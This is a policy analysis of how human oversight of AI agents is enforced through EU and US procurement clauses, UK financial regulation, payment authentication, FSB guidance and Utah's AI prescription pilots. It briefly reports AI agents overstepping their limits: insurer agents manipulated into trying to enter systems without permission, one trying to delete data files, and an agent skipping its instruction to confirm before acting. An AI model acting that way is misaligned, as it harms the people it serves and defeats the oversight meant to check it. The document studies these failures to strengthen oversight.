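The guide uses two examples, a system that grants public aid and a smart insulin pump. If a faulty sensor led the pump's AI to propose the wrong dose and no doctor checked it, the patient could be harmed. AESIA concludes that a person must be present at some point in the process, but accepts that involving someone in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. One recommended measure is headed "Awareness. Forced error", which sounds like the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues call canaries.

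| Question | prEN 18229-3, if the Commission cites it | Spain's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No one directly | No one |
| In what words? | Requirements and guidance | "Practical recommendations" |
| What test? | Includes a test for automation bias, of unknown strictness | A self-assessment questionnaire |
| Who checks? | Usually the provider before sale; authorities afterwards | The provider |
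| What happens on failure? | The provider loses the presumption and must prove compliance another way | Nothing under the guide itself |

Following the Spanish guide gives a provider no presumption of conformity, even in Spain. But a company selling a recruitment agent there would be unwise to ignore advice from the agency that supervises AI. The guide also costs €105.20 less than the German edition of the draft standard.

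## Government purchasing rules

A government can make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, even before Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies or CEN and CENELEC finish their standard. But public buyers have rarely used contracts to specify how people should supervise AI agents. The European Commission's model clauses on human oversight are optional, US agencies can waive their own oversight rules, and the newest US contract clause is mainly about protecting data.

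### What a buyer can demand

A ministry that buys a recruitment agent can write its own requirement into the contract: "The agent shall not send a rejection without a recorded decision by a recruiter." It can then inspect the logs, and withhold payment or terminate the contract if the supplier doesn't comply. Suppliers can refuse these terms, but the terms are binding on any supplier that accepts them.

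A contract can also cover products that the law leaves out. Article 14 doesn't cover the Lisbon travel agent, but a ministry that uses it to book staff travel could require a stop control and approval for every non-refundable ticket.

The main weakness is that the buyer has to enforce the contract. A rejected applicant is not a party to it and usually can't sue under it. The ministry may be reluctant to enforce it, because proving that its recruiters approve everything would embarrass the ministry as well as the supplier.

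### The EU's human oversight clause

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that a public body can attach to its contract with a supplier. Article 7 of the template copies most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, including the five things that overseers must be able to do. But under the contract, the supplier owes the duty to the buyer, who can enforce it without waiting for a regulator.

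The copy requires the supplier to provide oversight through "either one or both of the following types of measures", but it doesn't list the two types. In the Act, these are measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that it leaves to the deployer. A ministry should restore the list, because otherwise it and the supplier could disagree about who is responsible for which measures.

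Copying Article 14 also imports its vague words, such as "effectively" and "appropriate". The template's remedy is Annex F, an optional page for the specific measures that the supplier must put in place before delivery. The Commission leaves it blank. For the recruitment agent, a ministry might write:

- The agent holds each rejection email for 24 hours, during which a recruiter can cancel it.
- The agent sends no more than 50 rejections a day.
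- In a test before delivery, recruiters working at their normal pace catch at least 170 of 200 planted wrongful rejections.

An inspector could check all of these. The test is also large enough to be informative. If recruiters catch 170 of the planted errors (85%), the true catch rate is probably between about 79% and 89%, assuming the results are independent. A test with only 20 planted errors would give a much wider range.

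The template supports this kind of test. Before delivery, the supplier must check that the system complies with the clauses, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must run the tests in the buyer's environment. This right to request tests is probably the most useful one in the document, because a test inside the ministry would cover both the supplier's interface and the ministry's workload.

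The clauses don't specify who sets the thresholds, and they let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the ministry leaves Annex F blank, the supplier could set itself an easy test, much as a Microsoft team can under Goal A5.

### What the supplier must hand over

The supplier must deliver technical documentation that lets the buyer or a third party assess whether the system complies. The documentation includes an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs and a basic description of its user interface. The instructions for use must also describe the oversight measures.

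The system must also record events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs under its control during the contract and hands them over at the end. Real-time access is optional, but the ministry should ask for it because it might otherwise learn of problems much later, such as recruiters spending two seconds on each rejection.

The ministry can audit the supplier once a year or when the system changes substantially. The supplier must let auditors interview its staff and visit its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the ministry sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default.

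The clauses set no fine or price reduction for a default. The consequences depend on the rest of the contract and on national law, so a ministry that wants the right to withhold payment should include it in the main agreement.

The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's time. A large ministry can afford this, but a small town might never use its right to an audit. The buyer is allowed to publish the conclusions, so several towns could benefit from one audit. Published conclusions would also provide some independent evidence on whether oversight works. Such evidence is scarce because so much of the data on approval prompts comes from Anthropic.

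### Who has to use the EU clauses

No public body has to use the EU's template of model contractual AI clauses. The Commission calls it a "working document in progress" that does not reflect its official position, and makes buyers fully responsible for how they use it. The European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses* page said public bodies could adopt the 2023 version voluntarily after judging whether it suited the purchase. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the current version, published on 5 March 2025, as non-binding too.

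The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a light version of the clauses for AI that is not high-risk. Before legislators finished the AI Act, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most purchases would probably fall under the light version. Sanchez-Graells argued that if providers could decide for themselves whether a system was high-risk, they and their public customers could also use that decision to avoid the stricter clauses.

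The final Act lets providers make that judgment for some systems, so the warning still applies. But a careful buyer can ignore the provider's label. The high-risk template can be used even for algorithmic systems that don't count as AI under the Act, and a ministry is free to use the template's oversight clause for an AI agent that books travel.

### US rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the main rules on oversight bind the agencies that use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact AI". Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* gives the definition as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding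 or significant effect on rights or safety. An AI agent used for recruitment would probably qualify, while one used for travel probably would not.

The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, training, and "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". That phrase doesn't specify which actions need approval. It could mean that a recruiter must approve each rejection, or that an alert when the rejection rate jumps is enough.

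The consequences of noncompliance are clearer than the duty itself. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document the practices. According to the National Law Review, they must pause or stop any high-impact AI that does not comply. This is stricter than Microsoft's Goal A5, which requires only a plan for managing the gap.

But an agency's chief AI officer, who works for the agency that wants to use the system, can waive any of the practices. The agency has to publish the waiver with a justification and report it to OMB, so outsiders can at least see and criticise it.

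FedScoop, which covers federal technology, found after the deadline that some agencies had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassification may be proper if an agency first applied the label too broadly. It is also an easy way to avoid the requirements, because an agency can argue that an agent's ranking is just one factor in a decision and therefore not its "principal basis".

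A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to "communicate clear and specific requirements" to vendors, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). That is good advice, but a purchasing officer can't get a specific requirement from the phrase "additional human oversight".

### The General Services Administration's clause

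The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts through which US agencies buy commercial products, has gone further and written duties for suppliers. Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a paragraph headed "Human Oversight". Suppliers had to give the government a means of oversight, intervention and traceability. If a system used "agentic processes", it also had to summarise the steps between input and output, including:

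- its actions and decision points
- which model it used for each task, and why
- how it retrieved information, with links to its sources and relevant excerpts

The last item would help with mistakes that approval prompts handle badly, such as the misread conference date. Showing an excerpt from the conference website next to the ticket date could make the mistake obvious, if the agent quoted the right passage and the traveller read it.

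However, the draft did not require the agent to wait for approval. It also relied on the system's own summaries, which could be as misleading as the displayed reasoning OpenAI had warned about.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected that most contractors don't run the underlying model and can't force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. It said the big developers sell on standard terms and won't negotiate them.

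This difficulty is real, even though the Coalition has an obvious interest in lighter duties. A contractor that adds a recruitment screen to someone else's model can build a stop button but may be unable to explain why the model ranked one applicant above another. The Coalition suggested, among other things, that GSA negotiate directly with the model developers and publish a list of those that accept its terms. This seems better than asking hundreds of small contractors to negotiate, because GSA has far more bargaining power.

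The Coalition also identified a conflict between privacy and oversight. To protect government data, the June draft required suppliers to process it "without human content review" in normal operation. Read literally, this could stop a contractor's own staff from checking an agent's output for mistakes. The Coalition asked GSA to clarify whether suppliers could still carry out safety or quality reviews, including those the government had ordered.

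### What the final clause requires

GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier and could also add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) says that GSA planned to include the clause from 6 November in an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts.

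The clause covers purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents, and expressly includes agentic systems. It applies when the model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. A contractor that uses AI only internally is generally exempt.

Several of its terms could help with oversight:

- **Testing:** The government can run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness and other factors of its choice.
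- **Changes:** The supplier must report, within seven days, a material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints.
- **Breaches:** The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- **Suspension:** The government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed this only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problem.

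Automated assessments can show how a model behaves, but not whether a recruiter notices its mistakes. An agency would have to test people as well to find that out, which the EU template allows.

The duty to report changes could matter more for agents. If a federal supplier replaced approval prompts with an automated check by default, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, the agency might see that as weakening a constraint. The supplier could cite Anthropic's experiment in its defence. Either way, having to report the change would let the agency decide whether to keep using the product.

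If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order. Both drafts tied this liability to GSA's "unbiased AI principles", which required truthful and politically neutral answers, rather than to human oversight. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft also gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

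Neither Will nor Wiley mentions the human oversight paragraph when describing the final clause, so their accounts don't show whether it was kept. An agency that wants an approval prompt or a stop button should require it in its own order.

### When the buyer overrides the supplier's safeguards

A contract can also remove protections. According to Wiley, the final GSA clause takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. Suppliers' terms include some of the few enforceable rules on agents, such as Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review AI recommendations about employment.

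The March draft let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier whose agent refused some high-risk tasks, as OpenAI's Operator did, could have breached those terms.

One argument for GSA's position is that an elected government is accountable for how it uses its tools, and a private company should not be able to veto lawful public work. That argument is weaker if the agency overrides a company's safeguard without an adequate one of its own to replace it.

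There appears to be no public case in which a government rejected or penalised a supplier because its oversight features were badly designed. The closest case is almost the reverse, since the supplier was the one asking for limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the first GSA draft in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

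A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September. In August, another federal court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The dispute was about permitted uses, not prompts or stop buttons. But a limit on autonomous weapons is a demand for human control, and the case gives suppliers no reason to think that asking for more human control helps them win contracts.

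### State guidance without purchasing force

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Its early work was mainly about security and identity, such as how an agent proves whom it acts for and what it may access. NIST also asked for views on human controls, including approval for consequential actions, as part of a wider inquiry into securing agents. Proof of identity, like a valid token in MCP, would not show that a traveller wanted the agent to buy a particular ticket.

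NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but purchasing rules can make them binding on suppliers. GSA's March draft required suppliers to provide documentation consistent with NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework. If NIST published a standard on when agents should ask for approval, GSA could cite it in the same way. Companies that helped write the standard would then have influenced the terms of their own contracts.

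The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025), which is guidance for public servants, includes meaningful human control at the right stages among its ten principles. It advises having people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. It also says that people may be unable to review every response from a tool such as a chatbot, which makes testing before launch more important. Suppliers have no duty to follow the guidance unless a department puts it in a contract.

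Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents more directly. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, which much of the companies' guidance leaves out. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't bind suppliers, like Google's and Anthropic's advice, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high-stakes.

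### Who can enforce the purchasing rules

| Question | EU model clauses, once in a contract | M-25-21 | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The supplier | Federal agencies | The contractor, and subcontractors that handle government data |
| In what words? | "shall" and "must", qualified by "appropriate and proportionate" | Agencies "must" apply minimum practices | "must", softened in places to "reasonable" or "best" efforts |
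| What test? | Thresholds set in advance; Annex F can specify oversight measures | No fixed test of whether oversight works | Assessments that the government chooses |
| Who checks? | The buyer or its auditor | The agency itself, which reports to OMB | The contracting agency |
| What happens on failure? | A deadline, then default under the contract | The agency must stop using the system or publish a waiver | Suspension or termination, with limited liability for removal costs |

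The EU clauses are the only voluntary entries in the table, but they are the strongest on oversight because a buyer can specify a result and test for it with its own staff.

None of this wording can be traced to a company's design guidelines. The EU template takes its oversight clause from the AI Act. GSA's March draft cites statutes, an executive order, OMB memoranda and NIST's framework, but no company or consortium guidance on how agents should interact with people. The clearest evidence that companies may have influenced the final GSA clause is in the public comments, where they mostly asked for narrower duties. For example, the Coalition asked GSA to replace the absolute requirement that a model "must be truthful" with a requirement to make commercially reasonable efforts, and the final clause uses the phrase "reasonable efforts".

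## Sector regulators in finance and medicine

A sector regulator can require an approval step across a whole industry, not just in its own contracts as a government buyer can. Banks and doctors need licenses, and a regulator that can attach conditions to those licenses can control how they use agents without an AI statute. Payment law already makes banks ask customers to confirm many online payments, and Utah has set the number of patients for whom a physician must approve an AI's prescriptions.

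### What the Financial Conduct Authority expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out what this means for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents.

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. The FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their agents have, what risks this creates and which controls they need. Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank has to work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and how the customer can get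 help. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents.

None of this requires an agent to ask before paying. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes approving each transaction and setting limits in advance as two possible ways to authorise an agent. A week later, the regulator gave firms examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

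### Where the expectations get their force

Three existing sets of rules make it risky for a firm to ignore the page:

- **The Consumer Duty** requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm.
- **The senior managers regime** makes named executives answerable for their part of the business, and the FCA can fine or ban them. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, and Albu adds that this holds even if another company built the AI.
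- **Authorisation** is compulsory for regulated activities such as payment services and credit broking, and carrying them on without it can be a crime. Albu reports that a company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent about interest rates, and the agent takes out a £5,000 loan in the customer's name. No rule mentions an approval prompt, but the FCA could ask why the bank had not foreseen the harm. It could fine the bank or order compensation. It could also attach a requirement to the bank's permission, for example that customers confirm every loan. That requirement would be as specific as a good purchase contract, and the bank couldn't negotiate it away. Albu's account of the November page mentions no such requirement so far.

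A bank might not be protected even if it showed an approval prompt. Published evidence now shows that people approve most of what agents ask them to approve, so a firm would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen careless approvals.

The Consumer Duty's weakness is that "foreseeable harm" has no fixed test. The firm first decides what harm is foreseeable, and the FCA might not examine that decision until customers have lost money. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they can't sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty. The Duty might even push firms to ask customers for fewer approvals. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, asks whether the Duty requires banks to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them.

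### The approval step in payment law

Strong customer authentication is a much more precise rule. The EU introduced it in its second Payment Services Directive of 2015, and the UK adopted it in the Payment Services Regulations 2017. When someone pays online, their bank or other payment provider must check at least two of these three independent elements: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

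For the €412 flight to Lisbon, it could work like this:

1. The agent fills in the airline's payment page.
2. The traveller's bank sends a request to the traveller's phone, showing the amount and the payee.
3. The traveller unlocks the banking app with a fingerprint and confirms.
4. The bank produces a code that works only for €412 and only for that airline. If either changes, the code is invalid.

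Baum and Laux would call this a gate. It is stronger than the agent's own approval prompt because the bank requests the approval, so an agent that has lost the instruction "confirm before acting", as Summer Yue's apparently did, can't skip it. The agent also can't get approval for €412 and then charge €4,120.

The law also gives banks a financial reason to comply. If a bank does not require authentication when it should, it generally has to bear the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

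But the rule is designed to stop fraud, not mistakes such as a wrong date. Confirming a mistaken booking may even leave the traveller worse off, because the right to a refund for unauthorised payments doesn't cover a payment the traveller approved.

### Which payments can skip it

Payment law specifies which actions need approval, unlike most companies' guidance for agents. Under the EU's 2018 technical standards, a provider can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many it exempts in a row. It can also skip authentication for payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee.

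The most interesting exemption is for payments that a provider's own analysis rates as low-risk. How large these can be depends on how much fraud the provider has suffered. For online card payments, the limits are:

| Provider's fraud rate | Largest payment it can exempt |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.13% | €100 |
| Up to 0.06% | €250 |
| Up to 0.01% | €500 |

The traveller's €412 payment could therefore go through without a prompt, but only if the provider has a very good record.

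This would be a good model for agents. A company could let its agent make larger purchases without asking as its measured rate of wrong purchases fell, and would have to restore the confirmation prompts if the rate rose. The company would need an accurate count of mistakes, which are harder to count than frauds because some travellers will blame themselves for a booking on the wrong date and never report it.

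### When an agent pays

Strong customer authentication relies on the assumption that whoever holds the password and the phone is the customer. If the traveller has given an agent a password and access to text messages, and the bank sends its codes by text, the agent might be able to complete both checks itself. The bank would then have a record of authentication for a payment the traveller had not seen. The checks are harder to delegate when one of them requires a fingerprint.

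The law is also unclear when a customer gives an agent standing permission to pay. Payment initiation services start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's explicit consent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says an AI version might interpret what the customer wants over time and pay without an instruction for each transaction. It would then be uncertain who "initiated" the payment and who is liable if it goes wrong, although the regulated provider would remain responsible for what its system does.

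The UK Treasury has acknowledged that existing payment rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", according to Pinsent Masons, and is consulting on changes. It proposes moving more of the detail into the FCA's Handbook, which would let the regulator adjust the approval step as agents develop but would also make the step easier to weaken. In the meantime, Freshfields suggests that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract. This could help travellers too, because a developer that has to pay for bad purchases has more reason to prevent them.

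Any reform should keep the bank's request separate from the agent. For example, the traveller could authenticate a list of airlines and a €600 limit for one trip. The bank would then enforce the limit itself, without prompting the traveller for every purchase.

### Triggers for human approval

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, has addressed human approval of agents' actions more directly. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. Under this guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, and supervise agents more intensively in higher-risk uses.

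The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the report's case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

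The guidance consists of twelve voluntary practices. The FSB's July presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a reference for directors and senior managers, not an international standard. But in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expected the draft to influence supervisors. A national regulator that already requires banks to manage their risks could ask a bank for its list of triggers and treat the lack of one as evidence of poor risk management.

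Much depends on what triggers human oversight. Shankar S, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, quotes two examples from the June draft. In one, a person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score. In the other, customer service staff get an alert when software detects that a customer is frustrated. Shankar S objects that oversight should be independent of the system it oversees.

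This objection is strong because an agent that has misread the conference date may be entirely confident, and a traveller who doesn't yet know about the mistake won't sound frustrated. Better triggers would be facts that separate software can check, such as an amount above €200, a new payee or a non-refundable fare. The word "risk-based" allows these triggers, but each firm still chooses its own.

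Another respondent, Stephen T, wanted the FSB to turn its advice on stopping agents into something an examiner could test. For high-risk agents, a firm would set a maximum time between deciding to stop an agent and fully deactivating it. The shutdown would have to cancel the agent's credentials and those of any other agents it had started, and the firm would rehearse it regularly. This is more useful than requiring a stop button, which may do little if the agent still has access to the payment system.

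### Is accountability enough?

Some officials doubt that human approval is the right goal. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. A bank and its managers would then answer for what an agent does, whether or not anyone approved the action.

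The FSB's June draft took a similar position. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft set out six models of oversight. In the most hands-on model, people approved every rule before the firm used it. For agents, the FSB favoured "human-in-command", where people oversee the limits on an agent's autonomy rather than its individual decisions, because reviewing every decision doesn't scale. It expected firms to increasingly need other AI systems to monitor the agents and alert people.

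The case for accountability is sound but limited. A bank that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find whatever control works best, while a bank that only has to show an approval prompt has less reason to look for something better. Because people review long series of approvals badly, making banks pay for mistakes will often protect customers better than requiring prompts.

But accountability works mainly after the harm. If an agent empties a customer's account, a fine the following year doesn't help the customer pay rent this month, and a manager may accept a small risk of a fine in return for a cheaper process. Accountability also depends on someone noticing the mistake and tracing it to the agent. It seems sufficient for frequent, reversible actions, and approval is worth adding for the few that are large or permanent. The FSB's final guidance, which includes triggers for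 riskier cases, is closer to this position than its draft was.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Normally, only licensed professionals may legally prescribe medicine. An AI that issues prescriptions by itself therefore needs an exception, and the state can choose which safeguards to require in return.

On 5 October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens in stages:

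| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot starts with a gate and moves to what Baum and Laux would call a switch. The short list is a preset limit that protects patients at every stage, even if the physician is tired.

An earlier pilot shows how Utah makes such terms binding. In January, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills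 through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions for Doctronic to several laws, including those on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing.

Utah is only partly an example of a regulator using old powers, because its legislature created the AI office in 2024. But the pressure to comply comes from much older licensing law. A company must accept supervision to get the exemption.

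### Why an inspector can test this

An inspector could check the first stage of Nolla's pilot by listing the first 100 patients and comparing when a physician approved each prescription with when it went out. If any prescription went out before it was approved, the company broke the rule, and the inspector can say so without having to decide what "appropriate oversight" means.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must review Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class by itself. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%.

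Like other approval logs, these records don't show how carefully the physician read each case. The thresholds count patients rather than errors. A good rule would state how many mistakes stop the AI from moving to the next stage. Utah could also test the physicians with a few planted errors.

### What the thresholds rest on

There seems to be little evidence for the particular numbers. Utah used 250 renewals per drug class for one pilot and 100 patients for the other, which suggests that the numbers are judgment calls.

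If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is about a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake, so the AI would probably pass the first stage with a perfect record. The chance falls to 29% for 250 patients and 8% for 500. Even if physicians catch every mistake and find none in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Sampling has the same problem, because a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals is again only 100 cases. It would reveal a common fault fairly quickly but could easily miss a rare one, such as a dangerous combination of two drugs.

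Doctronic's own evidence, according to Deseret News (2026), was that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This is encouraging, but a physician's plan can be wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how serious the mismatches were. It is also weak evidence about Nolla's AI, because a new prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen.

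In Utah's defence, the pilots are supposed to produce the missing evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its agreements as a way to gather data before making policy, not as an endorsement of the technology. Starting with acne creams is sensible because most mistakes should do limited harm. The same 100-patient threshold would be harder to justify for a heart drug.

### Who can enforce the rules

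| Question | Consumer Duty | Strong customer authentication | Utah's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Regulated financial firms | Banks and other payment providers | The company running the pilot |
| In what words? | Deliver "good outcomes" and avoid foreseeable harm | Check two independent elements, and tie the code to the amount and payee | Physicians review a set number of cases, then a sample |
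| What test? | No fixed test; the FCA looks at what happens to customers | Whether the provider applied the check or a listed exemption | Whether the records show the required reviews |
| Who checks? | The firm, then the FCA | The provider's financial regulator | Physicians check prescriptions; the state monitors the pilot |
| What happens on failure? | Fines, compensation or limits on the firm's permission | The provider generally bears the loss, and its regulator can act | Utah's scheme provides for time to fix the problem, restitution to users and civil fines |

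The consequences in the last column come from JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, which describes Utah's agreements in general, so Nolla's terms may differ.

The EU adopted strong customer authentication four years before Microsoft published its eighteen guidelines, so the requirement did not come from industry guidance for AI. The origin of the FSB's triggers is less certain. The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after receiving comments on the draft, and it had promised to publish those comments unless respondents objected (FSB, 2026). Researchers can therefore compare the companies' responses with the final wording. CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules prevent the same comparison for the European standard.

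## Two precedents, web accessibility and driver monitoring

Design guidelines have become law before. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an industry body that writes web standards, published voluntary advice on making websites usable for disabled people, and American and European rules now require many organisations to follow it. Advice on keeping drivers attentive is a less direct precedent. It stayed voluntary for years while crashes accumulated, and it is harder to show that the later rules came from it.

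### From "sufficient contrast" to 4.5:1

The first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from 1999, called for "sufficient contrast" between text and background colours. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a page's contrast was sufficient. In WCAG 2.0, published in 2008, the W3C replaced the phrase with a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5:1 for ordinary text.

Anyone can calculate the ratio, which is (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white scores 1.05 / 0.05, or 21:1. The grey with the colour code #767676 scores 4.54:1 on white and passes. The next lighter grey, #777777, scores 4.48:1 and fails, although hardly anyone could see the difference.

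The W3C derived its 4.5:1 contrast threshold from 3:1, an existing minimum for people with ordinary eyesight. It multiplied that minimum by 1.5 to account for the lower contrast sensitivity of people with moderately poor eyesight. Utah's 100-patient threshold for AI prescriptions has no comparable derivation.

The W3C wrote the 61 criteria in WCAG 2.0 to be testable and sorted them into three levels, A, AA and AAA. Laws generally require the first two, which leave out most advice that was hard to test. In 1999, the guidelines made using the "clearest and simplest language" appropriate to a site a top priority, but the nearest criterion in WCAG 2.0, on reading level, is only AAA. Plain language probably helps more people than the small increases in text contrast that AA can require, so the guidelines became enforceable partly by demoting useful advice.

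### Into purchasing rules, then into law

Governments first applied the guidelines to their own purchases. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. The agency that writes the law's technical rules borrowed from the 1999 guidelines for the first version and incorporated WCAG 2.0 by name in 2017. The W3C had no power over software companies, but those that wanted federal customers now had a reason to meet its criteria.

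Europe's standard, EN 301 549, also began as a tool for public purchasing. Early versions attached WCAG 2.0 as an electronic file, and a later one adopted WCAG 2.1 (Wikipedia, *EN 301 549*). EU law then applied accessibility requirements to public bodies' websites. The European Accessibility Act, which took effect on 28 June 2025, extended them to many private services, including online shops, banks and airline ticket sales (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026).

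The newest version of the standard, V4.1.1, refers to WCAG 2.2. It also maps its clauses to the Accessibility Act so that the EU can cite it for that law, according to a hidde.blog post by a contributor to the standard. Ireland's National Disability Authority expects the citation on 16 December 2026. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* argues that campaigners can use the standard to show that accessibility is "not a vague objective".

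Private companies have therefore had a legal duty for about 17 months without a harmonised standard for it. The EU made the opposite choice for Article 14 of the AI Act, postponing it partly because the standards were late. In Denmark the two choices have differed little in practice. According to notes from a February 2026 meeting of the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026), the Danish regulator was monitoring 86 websites, 16 products and 26 companies, but only through dialogue, and would not actively enforce the duty until the standards were ready. It also would not challenge companies that claimed compliance was an undue burden, or ask for their evidence.

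The United States has also postponed its deadlines. A 2024 rule requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible, and those serving at least 50,000 people originally had until 24 April 2026. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), published four days before that deadline, gave them another year. Smaller governments have until April 2028.

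### A confirmation rule for websites

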